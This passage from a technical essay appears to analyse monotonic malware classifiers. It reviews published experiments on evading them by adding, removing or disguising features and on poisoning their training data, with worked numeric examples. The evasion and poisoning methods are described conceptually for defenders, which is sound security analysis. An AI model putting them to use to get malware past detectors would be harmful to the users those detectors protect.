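ERDALT is a neural network that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its first layer, L, computes weighted sums of the original features, without constants or an activation function, and passes them to a monotonic network. Training penalises L if any of its outputs is negative for a known perturbation vector. Other penalties reduce classification errors and push each new feature towards a single original one.

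In the example, replacing one CreateFile call with CreateFileEx has the perturbation vector (−1, 1). A combination with weight a on CreateFile and b on CreateFileEx changes by b − a, so it is safe if b is at least a. If the attacker can also add unnecessary CreateFile calls, with the vector (1, 0), then a can't be negative. If the attacker can replace either function with the other, a and b must be equal.

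Proposition 3 gives the conditions under which this works in general. It states that ERDALT is robust if the set of all perturbation vectors that the attacker can produce is finite and known during training. The proof breaks an attack into single changes. If n changes turn P into P′, their effects add up to the total difference in features:

φ(P′) − φ(P) = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

Because L only computes weighted sums, the same holds for the new features:

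L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

Training has made L non-negative for every vector in the set, so every term on the right is non-negative. The new features therefore can't decrease, and neither can the score of the monotonic network that takes them as input.

The argument holds only if L is non-negative for every vector on the list, without even small violations. A training penalty alone doesn't ensure this, but a developer can check the finished layer against each vector. If L is non-negative for the listed vectors, it is also non-negative for their sums and positive multiples, so a developer who has listed the effect of adding one call doesn't need to list the effect of adding ten.

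The requirement of a finite set excludes proportions, because the effect of adding content depends on the program and no finite list contains every case. If 300 of a file's 1,000 bytes are the suspicious byte, adding 1,000 other bytes lowers that byte's share by 15 percentage points, but the same addition lowers it by only about 0.3 points if the file has 300 out of 10,000.

Even so, ERDALT used 84.9% of the byte features in the experiment, as well as 94.2% of the string features. A share can become safe in combination with file size. For files of at least 1,000 bytes, the quantity

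share + (file size / 1,000)

never falls when content is added. In the original example it rises from 0.30 + 1 = 1.30 to 0.15 + 2 = 2.15. It isn't very informative, though. For a file of a million bytes, the size term is 1,000 and the share is at most 1, so the combination measures little except size.

Gimenez and colleagues trained ERDALT on EMBER's features and the 1,033 examples. They also removed its two main parts in turn to see what each contributed:

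| Combining layer | Monotonic network | AUC | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| No | Yes | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Yes | No | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The combining layer improved both accuracy and resistance on its own. Monotonicity helped only once that layer was in place, when it cut successful evasions from 18 to 8 out of 200 but lowered AUC by 1.3 points. This fits the theory, in which premise 4 is useful only if premise 3 holds. The remaining 8 evasions show that the conditions of Proposition 3 weren't met, either because the examples didn't cover every effect or because L was still negative for some of them. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust, and reserve "certifiably robust" for monotonic models with a monotonic feature map.

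### How much of the protection comes from the features

Gimenez and colleagues also compared these methods with adversarial training, which adds altered malware, labelled "malicious", to the training data. All the defences used the same 1,033 examples and EMBER's features.

| Defence | Model | AUC | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Ordinary boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
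| Feature selection | Monotonic boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest or ordinary boosted trees | 97.6% | about 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

Once the selection rule had removed the fragile features, ordinary tree models resisted all eight attacks and scored 7 to 8.5 AUC points higher than the monotonic trees. Most of the measured gain in resistance therefore came from feature selection. Someone who expected only these attacks would have no reason to choose the monotonic model.

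However, the attacks were fairly weak, since they were all black-box and had only 60 seconds each. Even for these attacks, no evasions in 200 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

Herzog and colleagues tested a stronger attacker against ordinary trees that use only safe features. Added code can't lower any of their Android features, so premise 3 holds for every additive attack. Their white-box attack still succeeded 100% of the time against both a random forest and ordinary boosted trees, by raising features that these models associated with benign apps. Averaged over all the detectors without a monotonicity constraint, success rates varied by attack, from 61.3% for one of the black-box attacks to 96.4% for the white-box attack.

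The Android detectors had 10,000 features, many of which an attacker could use as benign evidence, so the same attack might do less damage to a Windows detector with a small set of carefully chosen features. But nothing in the ordinary trees that Gimenez and colleagues tested prevents it. Only the monotonic trees have a proof of robustness, which covers any attack that doesn't lower any of the selected features. Whether that includes every attack a malware author can make depends on how well the 1,033 examples represent those attacks.

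## Removing or replacing malicious evidence, and poisoning the training data

Even with safe features and a monotonic classifier, the guarantee still depends on premise 2, that the attacker can make only the changes in the threat model. The threat models in most of the experiments so far allow little besides additions. An attacker who can also remove or disguise malicious evidence can lower a monotonic detector's score.

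The repaired version of the invented detector adds 3 for recording keystrokes and 2 for deleting backups, and ignores help pages and installer text. Malware that does both scores 5. If its author removes or hides the keystroke recorder, the score drops to 2, which is still high enough at the threshold of 2 used so far. A defender who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms loses that margin:

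| Evidence removed or hidden | Score | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Deleting backups | 3 | flagged | flagged | missed |
| Recording keystrokes | 2 | flagged | missed | missed |
| Both | 0 | missed | missed | missed |

Monotonicity ensures that removing a feature never raises the score, but it doesn't limit how far the score can fall. This helps attackers, who can remove any feature without risking a higher score. With the original weights, removing help pages would have raised the score by 1.5.

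Monotonicity doesn't guarantee robustness to the removal of benign features, although Herzog and colleagues write that it makes their detector, MalSets, robust to this. In the earlier two-channel example, help pages raised an app's score from 4 to 4.25. If the app had those pages from the start and its author deleted them, the score would fall back to 4, and a detector with a threshold of 4.1 would miss the app.

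As with features that can fall by a limited amount, the defender can find the worst case by running the model once, with every feature that an attacker could hide at its lowest value. If the attacker can hide any k features of a linear detector with yes-or-no features, the lowest possible score is

original score − (sum of the k largest weights among the features present)

For the invented malware and k = 1, this is 5 − 3 = 2.

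### Removal, substitution and concealment

Removing malicious evidence from a file changes the corresponding yes-or-no feature from 1 to 0. This may not weaken the attack, because some of the evidence that detectors use has no function. For example, malicious PDF files often contain fields that PDF readers don't need.

Substitution replaces the evidence with something that does the same job, so one feature falls and another may rise. If malware switches to a keystroke-recording method that the feature map doesn't recognise, the invented detector's score falls by 3, although the malware still records every keystroke. A defender who knows both methods can count them as one feature, as with the merged imports described earlier, but this doesn't help against a method the defender has never seen.

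Concealment, for example by packing or encryption, leaves the malicious content in the file but in a form the feature map can't read. It can lower many features at once. If packing hides both malicious features of the invented malware, the score falls to 0. Packing may also raise some features, since compressed and encrypted data have high entropy, which a monotonic detector can treat as suspicious. But the detector then has to flag packed malware on that evidence alone, and legitimate installers also contain compressed data.

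Gimenez and colleagues note that malware can't easily hide its harmful part once it is active, but that running programs in a controlled environment takes more time and equipment than analyzing them without running them. Malware can also check whether it is in a virtual machine and, if so, do nothing harmful.

### Verified insertions and deletions in PDF files

Yizheng Chen, Shiqi Wang, Dongdong She and Suman Jana tested monotonic classifiers against both additions and removals in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2020). The objects in a PDF file form a tree, in which one branch holds the pages and another can hold a script that runs when someone opens the file. Each of the classifiers' 3,514 yes-or-no features records whether a file contains a certain path through the tree, so inserting objects switches features on and deleting objects switches them off.

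The features cover 42 branches directly below the root. The researchers defined properties by the number of branches that an attacker can change:

- **Insertion:** the classifier still flags a malicious file after any insertion within one branch. Stricter versions allow insertions in 41 branches or all 42.
- **Deletion:** the classifier still flags a malicious file after any deletion within one branch. A stricter version allows deletions in two.

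Even a single branch allows large changes, because the page branch alone has 1,195 features.

For each property, the verified robust accuracy is the share of malicious test files that the classifier provably flags after every change the property allows. For most of the neural networks, the researchers calculated this share by giving each changeable feature a range from 0 to 1 and working out the range of possible outputs. This method can underestimate robustness but can't overestimate it. They trained their robust networks to minimise the ordinary error plus the worst error within such ranges.

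A proof of this kind gives a stronger guarantee than a test. One network, retrained on examples of inserted and deleted branches, still detected 84.6% of the files when an attacker with full knowledge of it made insertions in one branch, but its verified robust accuracy for those insertions was 0%, meaning that none of the files was proven safe from every such attack.

The monotonic classifiers were boosted trees. Deleting a whole branch is the worst deletion within that branch for these classifiers, so the researchers only had to test that case. The table shows three of the networks and the 100-tree monotonic classifier that the researchers used in most of the later attacks.

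| Model | False positive rate | Deletions, one branch | Deletions, two branches | Insertions, one branch | Insertions, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotonic trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Network trained for one-branch insertions and deletions | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Network trained for these and unlimited insertions | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

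(The paper puts the number of malicious test files at 3,461 in some places and 3,416 in others. The smaller number is more plausible, because the original test set had only 3,448.)

The monotonic trees matched or beat both specially trained networks on insertions but did far worse on deletions. Another network, trained only for insertions in 41 branches, did better than the trees on unlimited insertions, reaching 99.9% with a false positive rate of 2.3%.

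The 7.7% figure makes the monotonic trees look weaker than they are. The deletion properties allow changes that destroy the malicious script, and a classifier is then right to label the file benign. The researchers accepted this flaw because running every altered file during training would have taken too many resources.

### Attacks that both add and remove

The researchers then attacked the models without limiting the changes to any of these properties. Some types of attack produced only feature lists, while others produced real PDF files.

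The white-box attack on the monotonic trees used a solver to find the fewest feature changes that would evade detection, and it succeeded on every test file with at most 15 changes. The attack on the networks used a step-by-step search. It took up to 19 changes to evade the ordinary network on every file, and up to 68 for the network trained for all three properties. The network trained only for one-branch insertions and deletions still detected 7.4% of the files when the search ended. The comparison is biased towards the networks, because the solver finds the smallest change that works and the search may not.

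The researchers then rebuilt 495 of the altered feature lists as PDF files and ran them. None of the files that evaded the monotonic trees was still malicious, because the solver had deleted the harmful part. The network trained for all three properties did worse, since 12% of its altered files evaded it and were still malicious.

A black-box attack made random insertions, deletions and replacements, kept the most promising files and checked in a sandbox that they were still malicious. Every file evaded the network trained for one-branch changes, but this took up to 43 edits, compared with 2 for the ordinary network. The attack was ineffective against the monotonic trees and the network trained for all three properties. Deletions lowered the monotonic score, but some of them removed the exploit.

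Another attack took the suspicious objects out of a malicious file and put them into a benign one. The monotonicity guarantee doesn't apply here, because the new file lacks some of the original's features. The monotonic trees detected 48.8% of 250 such files, and the network trained for all three properties detected 50.8%, a difference of five files. The other models in the comparison detected none.

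Finally, the researchers designed an attack against each of the three strongest models. For the monotonic trees, they moved the exploit to another part of the file where it could still run. This substitutes one set of features for another, lowering those for the old location and raising those for the new one. A single move cut the detection rate to 29.7%, and further moves and deletions cut it to zero, with at most 10 feature changes per file.

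| Attack | Monotonic trees | Trained for one-branch changes | Trained for all three properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, feature lists only | 0% detected | 7.4% detected | 0% detected |
| The same, counting only working malware as evasion | 100% | 100% | 87.9% |
| Random edits, not designed for the model | attack ineffective | 0% | attack ineffective |
| Malicious objects moved into a benign file | 48.8% | 0% | 50.8% |
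| Designed for the model | 0% | evaded, with at least 263 feature changes per file | 44% after three weeks |

The best evidence for training against deletions comes from comparing the monotonic trees with the network trained for all three properties, which had almost the same false positive rate. The network held up much better than the trees against the attack designed for it, about equally well in two tests with real files, and worse in the rebuilt white-box test. The network trained only for one-branch changes failed completely in two tests that the trees at least partly withstood, so that training alone was not a general improvement on monotonicity.

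Moving the exploit worked partly because the classifiers' features recorded where an object was in the tree, so moving it switched one feature off and another on. A feature that recorded whether a script was at any of the known locations would not have changed. The researchers didn't test such a feature, and it would help only if the defender knew all the locations.

### Disguised Android malware in 2026

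More recent work on Android has made removing and disguising evidence more reliable. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds benign components to malicious apps and disguises suspicious ones. It can do this with permissions, function calls, web addresses and parts of the app such as background services.

The first white-box attacks targeted two linear detectors, Drebin and SecSVM, a more robust version of Drebin that limits how much the score can change when a feature changes. The tool evaded both on all 100 malicious apps, but it had to change an average of 6.2 features for SecSVM and only 1.0 for Drebin. Monotonicity doesn't impose such a limit, though here the limit only increased the number of changes the attacker needed.

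In black-box tests on four research detectors, the tool evaded detection for an average of 96% of apps from an older collection after 10 queries. On a newer collection, tested with three of the detectors, the average was 85%. Scano and colleagues also submitted 100 apps to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 commercial scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. Re-signing unaltered apps with a new certificate reduced the figure to 22%, so the alterations explain only part of the drop.

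Earlier studies often checked only that an altered app could be installed and started. Scano and colleagues ran 50 pairs of original and altered apps on a phone, for four minutes per app, and compared the function calls they made. In 46 pairs, the altered app made all the monitored calls the original made. Two of the failures came from repackaging software that broke even unaltered apps, and the other two from limits of the monitoring software. This test is much stricter than earlier ones, but it could miss damage to code that runs only after a delay or on a command from the attacker.

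None of the four research detectors was monotonic. The reported success rates also combine additions with disguises, and additions would be useless against a monotonic detector with suitable features. The rates therefore don't show how often disguise alone would succeed. Measuring that would require testing only the disguises against a monotonic detector such as MalSets.

### How costly is removal?

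Monotonicity may still be worthwhile even if attackers can evade detection by removing malicious evidence. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the five security properties in 2021, argue that a classifier with well-chosen monotonic features forces attackers to use more sophisticated methods. These methods may cost more and, in some settings, may stop the malware from working.

The PDF experiment is good evidence that careless removal breaks malware. The solver's smallest changes to the feature lists were useless in practice, and the random edits sometimes deleted the exploit. Scano and colleagues found a similar problem with an older Android tool that also disguised components. They ran 50 of the altered apps that its developers had published, and only 8 still behaved as before.

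Removing evidence can also take more work than adding it. An attacker can switch a feature on by adding one component, but may have to disguise many to switch it off, because the feature stays on as long as anything in the app triggers it. In the white-box tests, DroidBreaker did not try to switch off a feature if that meant disguising more than five components.

Malware can still work after its author hides evidence. Moving the exploit in a PDF file left it working, and DroidBreaker's altered apps passed the behaviour test 92% of the time. Scano and colleagues gave the same test to Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which only adds code. The attack's original version produced no working apps. After two repairs, only 32 of 50 apps passed according to the results table, or 38 according to the text. In this comparison, the quality of the tool mattered more than whether the attack only added content.

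This also weakens the claim by Herzog and colleagues that removing malicious features without breaking the malware is an open problem. The same paper cites DroidBreaker as evidence that removal and disguise are feasible. No tool can hide every feature of every app, but the attacker only has to hide enough of them to bring the score below the threshold.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that removal takes more skill, but not that it usually breaks malware. The extra effort may also be temporary, since one person can build a tool that many others can use. None of these experiments measured the working hours or money required, so they can't show whether monotonicity makes attacks unprofitable.

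A defender can undo the disguise before extracting features, which would restore premise 3. Scano and colleagues argue that this is harder than earlier work assumed. Software that analyses an app without running it can't easily determine which code is unreachable or which function an indirect call will reach, and removing the wrong code would break the analysis.

### Harmless files with malicious features

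Monotonicity also lets added content cause false alarms. Suppose a text editor has installer text and help pages, and includes a code library that can record keystrokes, though the editor never uses that function. With the original weights, the editor scores 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5 and passes. With the negative weights set to zero, it scores 3 and the detector flags it. Adding more help pages can't lower the score, as with the legitimate backup tool described earlier.

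In general, if the detector flags malware P, and a benign file B ends up with every feature at least as high as in P, then

f(φ(B)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ

so the detector must flag B as well. For example, an employee may forward a phishing email to the security team and ask whether it is genuine. The forwarded message contains every word of the original, so a monotonic filter that looks only at which words are present, and flagged the original, must also flag the question about it.

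Any detector that resists unlimited additions has this problem, even if its score isn't monotonic. Adding benign content to malware can produce the same list of features as adding malicious-looking content to a benign file. The detector uses only that list, so it must classify both files the same way.

More detailed features make such overlaps rarer. Herzog and colleagues report 32% of malware for a fixed list of 10,000 features and 3% when MalSets uses every feature string. These figures are probably the share of malicious apps whose visible features all appear together in some benign app.

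Someone could cause false alarms on purpose, to discredit a competitor's program or to make people ignore the detector's warnings. They would need to change the benign file or the material that goes into it, which is difficult for a program signed by its publisher but easier for a web page that accepts comments or an email thread that quotes earlier messages. Attackers usually gain more from evasion, but a defender who deletes flagged files automatically should consider this risk.

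### Poisoned training data

The monotonicity constraint limits which models training can produce, but the training data still determine which of those models results. Poisoning can therefore violate premise 1 while the detector stays monotonic.

Suppose a developer calculates the invented detector's weights as a naive Bayes filter does, from 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs. Of these, 400 malicious programs and 20 benign ones contain code that records keystrokes. The weight is

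log(0.40 / 0.02) = log 20 ≈ 3

An attacker then gets 380 harmless programs with unused keystroke-recording code into the benign data. Now 400 of the 1,380 benign programs have the feature, or 29%, and the weight falls to

log(0.40 / 0.29) ≈ 0.3

Malware that only records keystrokes used to score 3. It now scores 0.3, and the detector no longer flags it. The new weight is still positive, so the detector passes every check of premise 4, because those checks examine the weights or the outputs, not whether the detector catches malware.

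The added programs are harmless, so the attacker doesn't need anyone to mislabel them. An ordinary model might limit the damage by learning that keystroke-recording code is acceptable when it appears with certain harmless features. A monotonic model can't learn this exception, so it must either give the code less weight in every program or produce more false alarms. The constraint could therefore make this form of poisoning more effective.

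The monotonicity constraint also limits the damage in one way. With enough poisoned programs in its training data, an ordinary linear detector could learn a negative weight for recording keystrokes and treat it as a sign that a program is benign. If the weight must be non-negative, poisoning can at most reduce it to zero, which makes the detector ignore keystroke recording.

Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning, and that adding malicious features to benign apps could help someone poison MalSets. They didn't test this. In one experiment, they retrained detectors every month on data that could include correctly labeled malware altered by their white-box attack. The monotonic detectors had exactly the same F1 scores as without the attack. This was probably because the attack left the malware unchanged, since it makes only additions that lower the score,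 and additions can't lower a monotonic detector's score. The retraining data would then have contained nothing to poison the detectors.

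## What monotonicity costs in detection

Premise 1 limits the guarantee to malware that the detector flags before any attack. Poisoned training data can make a detector miss malware, and so can the monotonicity constraint, which stops the detector from using evidence that a program is benign.

### Why the constraint lowers detection

Suppose a company sells a remote-support tool, which lets a technician control a customer's computer. The tool records keystrokes, deletes old backups to free disk space, and comes with installer text and help pages, so it has all four features of the invented detector. With the original weights it scores 3 + 2 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2, so it passes. With the negative weights set to zero, it scores 5, so the detector flags it. The table compares it with four other programs, listing their features in the order keystrokes, backups, installer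 text, help pages.

| Program | Features | Original weights | Negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that records keystrokes | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3, flagged | 3, flagged |
| Malware that does both | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| Malware that deletes backups | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2, flagged | 2, flagged |
| Legitimate backup tool | (0, 1, 1, 1) | −1.5, passed | 2, flagged |
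| Legitimate remote-support tool | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.5, passed | 5, flagged |

The constraint first causes false alarms. To reduce them, a defender has to raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss malware. A threshold of 3 clears the backup tool but also the malware that deletes backups. Clearing the remote-support tool requires a threshold above 5, where the detector catches nothing.

In the extreme case Herzog and colleagues describe, malware differs from benign apps only in lacking benign features, so a monotonic detector cannot flag any malware without also flagging benign apps.

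However, an attacker can remove much of the accuracy advantage that an unconstrained detector has. The author of malware that does both harmful things can pad it until it has the same feature list as the remote-support tool, and a detector that clears the tool then misses the malware too. The detection performance lost to the defence, which Incer and colleagues call the "cost of security", is therefore a loss on unpadded malware.

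### The smallest possible number of mistakes

A benign file B "contains" a malicious file M if every feature is at least as high in B as in M. As with the forwarded phishing email, no monotonic detector can flag M and clear B at any threshold, so it must misclassify at least one of them, however much training data it has. The pair also lowers its AUC, since M can never score higher than B. In 4 of the table's 6 pairs of one malicious and one benign program, the benign program contains the malicious one. At best, a monotonic detector ranks the other two pairs correctly and gives equal scores in three of these four. AUC conventionally counts a tie as half a correct pair, so the highest possible AUC is 3.5/6, or about 0.58, compared with 1 for the original weights.

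A collection can have fewer unavoidable mistakes than conflicts, because one mistake can resolve several conflicts. The remote-support tool contains all three malicious programs, so wrongly flagging it resolves all three conflicts. But if two conflicting pairs have no file in common, the detector must make a separate mistake on each. The table has two such pairs: the remote-support tool with the malware that does both, and the backup tool with the malware that deletes backups. Every monotonic detector therefore makes at least two mistakes on these five programs, and the repaired detector makes exactly two.

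In general, the minimum number of mistakes equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that have no file in common. Call that number k. There must be at least k mistakes, one per pair. To see that k are enough:

1. Kőnig's theorem, a standard result about pairings, says that some set of k files includes at least one file from every conflicting pair. Set those k files aside.
2. Among the remaining files, no benign file contains a malicious one.
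3. Flag any file whose features are all at least as high as those of some remaining malicious file. This rule is monotonic and classifies every remaining file correctly, so it can be wrong only about the k files set aside.

Minzer (2025), in *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity*, states the result for functions defined on every possible list of yes-or-no features. *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (2026) gives it for any finite set of inputs with an ordering, which covers a real collection of files. Tao (2025), in *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, calls the minimum the optimal monotone error. In his small example with two features, this minimum is 3 mistakes, while a classifier that labels every point positive makes 8.

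Tao also notes that, once all the labels are known, a computer can find in polynomial time a monotonic classifier that makes the fewest possible mistakes. A developer can therefore check whether a set of features suits a monotonic detector before training one. This minimum error is optimistic because it applies to files whose labels the developer already knows, and a trained detector will usually do worse on new ones. It also gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight, although few defenders would consider them equally bad.

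### The first large measurement, in 2018

Incer and colleagues measured how much monotonicity reduced detection on more than 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They treated a program as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it.

They started with about 200,000 yes-or-no features and selected the safe ones by hand, as described earlier. Besides merging static and dynamic imports, they made several other changes so that they could keep more features:

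- **Packers:** the original detector had a feature for each packing tool. An attacker can easily switch tools, which turns one feature off and another on, so the researchers replaced them with a single feature for whether the program was packed at all.
- **Counts:** they turned the number of files a program opens, for example, into a series of yes-or-no features, such as "opened at least 32 files". Opening more files can only switch these on.
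- **Signatures:** anyone can create a new signature, so they used only trusted signers. A signer had to have signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and then pass a manual check.

They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacted and the sequences of Windows functions it called, because attackers can change both. About 100,000 features remained.

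To imitate real use, the researchers trained the detectors on 500,000 scans from before each of five dates and tested them on the next 40,000. On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The average gap was about 13 percentage points, ranging from 8 to 20 across the five dates.

Incer and colleagues call this gap the cost of security, but the constraint may account for only part of it, because the monotonic detector also used only about half of the 200,000 features that the ordinary one used. They reported no results for a detector trained on the reduced features without the constraint, which would separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of using fewer features.

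Both detectors also needed regular retraining. A newly trained ordinary detector caught 76.9% of malware from June 2014, while one trained in March 2013 caught 46.6% and had four times the false positive rate. A newly trained monotonic detector caught 57.2%, while the older one caught 44.3%, also with about four times the false positive rate. Premise 1 therefore weakens over time even if no attacker responds to the detector.

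### Flagging a file if either detector does

Incer and colleagues also combined the two detectors, flagging a program if either one did. Additions to a program still can't undo a detection by the monotonic detector. The ordinary detector catches additional malware, but an attacker may be able to evade it.

Two detectors produce more false alarms than one, so each part needs a higher threshold to keep the total at about 1%. This reduces the share of malware that the monotonic part catches. Averaged over the five dates, the results were:

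| Detector | Detection rate | Share of malware covered by the guarantee | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | none | 0.9% |
| Monotonic, reduced features | 61.9% | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Flagged by either | 75.2% | 56.0% | 1.0% |

The combination caught as much unaltered malware as the ordinary detector did, but its guarantee covered 56.0% of malware instead of 61.9%. Incer and colleagues write that evasion is "impossible" for the covered malware, which is true only if attackers keep to the changes in the threat model.

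### Android detectors with and without the constraint

Herzog and colleagues isolated the effect of the constraint better, because they compared versions of each design that used the same features. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024. They counted an app as malware if at least two VirusTotal scanners flagged it, and about one app in ten met that threshold.

They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, used the first half of 2022 to choose settings, and tested on the following 30 months. Each month, the detector picked the 400 new apps it was least certain about, and the researchers added their correct labels to its training data. This imitates a company whose analysts can examine only a few apps. Without any attack, the results were:

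| Design | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.375 | 0.131 | 64.9% |
| Boosted trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 37.2% |
| Drebin (linear) | 0.305 | 0.236 | 22.8% |
| MalSets | 0.481 | 0.384 | 20.2% |

MalSets, which constrains only its last layer, had the smallest relative drop in score of the four. Its score fell by 0.097, more than the linear detector's 0.069, but it started much higher. Even with the constraint, it did better than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison.

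The fully constrained DeepDrebin's F1 of 0.131 is lower than a detector would get by flagging every app. Malware made up 9.5% of the apps in the test period, so flagging everything would give a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 9.5% and an F1 of about 0.17. Such a detector would also be monotonic and impossible to evade, although the constrained DeepDrebin presumably raised far fewer false alarms.

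F1 also doesn't show how much of each loss comes from missed malware and how much from false alarms. The relative losses therefore can't be compared directly with the 13-point drop in detection that Incer and colleagues found at a nearly fixed false positive rate.

### Why a richer vocabulary helps

Most of the detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, which covered only 28% of a typical app's feature strings in the training year. MalSets reads every string. Herzog and colleagues' figures for containment, two of which appeared earlier, fall steadily as the detector sees more features:

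| Features the detector can see | Share of malware contained in a benign app |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 14% |
| Every string | 3% |

A benign app contains a malicious one only if it has every visible feature of the malicious app, so a single missing feature breaks containment. Suppose a malicious app's only visible features are permissions to use the internet and read contacts. Many messaging apps have both, so they contain it. If the detector can also see the web address to which the malware sends stolen contacts, a messaging app without that address no longer contains the malware.

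The chance that a benign app has all of a malware sample's visible features falls quickly as the number of those features grows. If the app has each feature with a probability of one half, independently of the others, it has all of them about once in 32 cases when the malware has 5 visible features, and about once in a million when it has 20. Real features are not independent, but the chance still falls as the number grows. Observing more features helps only if the malware has them, because the benign app can have extra features and still have all of the malware's.

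The 32% figure doesn't mean that a monotonic detector must miss 32% of malware. Some apps have very long feature lists, up to 36,265 strings against a median of 199, and the list of one benign app could include all the strings of many malicious apps. A detector could then catch all of those malicious apps with only one false alarm. The minimum number of mistakes depends on how many conflicting pairs have no file in common, a number Herzog and colleagues didn't report.

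Less containment does not guarantee better detection either. A web address that appears in only one malicious app removes a conflict, but the detector must still recognize the address as suspicious. Increasing the number of features from 10,000 to 100,000 raised F1 from 0.239 to 0.282 for the monotonic boosted trees and from 0.131 to 0.167 for the constrained DeepDrebin, but lowered it from 0.236 to 0.204 for the linear detector. A version of MalSets limited to the 100,000 features scored 0.386, nearly the same as the full version, which reads every string and scored 0.384. Reading every string did make the detector's confidence a better guide to which of its verdicts were correct.

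The highest F1 of any monotonic detector in the study, 0.405, came from another version of MalSets that used the same 100,000 features but learned its own representation of each one instead of using a text encoder. Much of the benefit therefore came from the longer feature list and max-pooling, and a defender may not need the text encoder to get it.

### Interpreting an attack success rate of zero

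None of Herzog and colleagues' five additive attacks evaded a monotonic detector. Two added benign code at random, two chose the code by querying the detector, and one had full knowledge of the detector.

This follows from Proposition 1. The researchers excluded the removal of features, so premise 2 held by definition. They combined each app's original features with those that the inserted code was known to add, instead of rebuilding the altered app and extracting its features again, so premise 3 held too. For malware that the detector had already flagged, only premise 4 remained, and the monotonic detectors satisfy it by design.

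The test therefore checks the implementation. It provides no evidence that real attackers only add content, or that the feature extractor works correctly on an altered app. Herzog and colleagues reason the same way when they report an attack success rate of zero "by monotonicity" for some additional monotonic detectors.

### Comparison with retrained detectors

Accuracy under attack is a better basis for choosing a detector because it counts both the malware that evades detection and the malware that the detector would have missed anyway. The table compares the F1 of MalSets with that of the best detector without the monotonicity constraint in each situation. RAMDA is an earlier Android detector built to resist added content, and DRMD is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

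| Situation | Best F1 without the constraint | MalSets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.481 (unconstrained MalSets) | 0.384 |
| Random code, features unknown to the attacker | 0.327 (RAMDA) | 0.384 |
| Random code, features known | 0.318 (RAMDA) | 0.384 |
| Code kept only if the score drops | 0.252 (RAMDA) | 0.384 |
| Search guided by queries | 0.360 (unconstrained MalSets) | 0.384 |
| White-box | 0.152 (RAMDA) | 0.384 |
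| White-box, retrained on attacked malware | 0.367 (unconstrained MalSets) | 0.384 |
| The same, but the attacker also avoids analysts | 0.341 (DRMD) | 0.384 |

The training data contained no altered malware in the five attacks before the table's last two rows. In this setting, the white-box attack reduced the unconstrained version of MalSets from 0.481 to 0.023. Even random additions by an attacker who didn't know the features put every unconstrained detector below MalSets.

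In the last two rows, the attacker altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and the altered apps replaced the originals in the monthly retraining. An attacker who stops as soon as an app passes leaves it close to the threshold, where the detector is uncertain and likely to select it for labelling. Retraining on these labels brought the unconstrained MalSets back up to 0.367, although the attack still succeeded 24.5% of the time. That score is 0.017 below the monotonic version's, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs, so this experiment doesn't show that either version is better.

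In the final row, the attacker kept adding code until the detector labelled the malware benign with enough confidence to avoid review by an analyst. The unconstrained MalSets fell to 0.303. DRMD scored highest of the unconstrained detectors at 0.341, below the monotonic MalSets at 0.384. The comparison also favours the unconstrained detectors, because it uses whichever of them scored best in each test, while a defender has to choose one in advance.

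Defenders can also retrain a detector on attacks they generate themselves. *REPLICANT* (2026) presents a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose which changes to make to Android malware and when to query the detector. When the program's developers trained a detector on its attacks, those attacks and the white-box attack that Herzog and colleagues used each succeeded less than 17% of the time. To keep the detector robust and accurate over three years, the developers had to alternate this training with labelling new apps. A monotonic detector also needs new labels to keep up with new malware, but it doesn't need examples of additive attacks.

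### When the trade is worth making

The answer depends mostly on how much malware would evade an ordinary detector by adding content. Call this share x, measured among the malware that the ordinary detector would otherwise catch. At a similar false positive rate, the monotonic detector catches more if

x > 1 − (monotonic detection rate / ordinary detection rate)

For Incer and colleagues' detectors, this is 1 − 61.9/74.6, or about 17%. The next table shows the same calculation for their combined detector, assuming that attackers make only changes that the threat model allows and that a share x of the malware caught only by the ordinary part evades it.

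| Share x that evades by adding content | Ordinary | Monotonic | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 62% | 75% |
| 25% | 56% | 62% | 70% |
| 50% | 37% | 62% | 66% |
| 75% | 19% | 62% | 61% |
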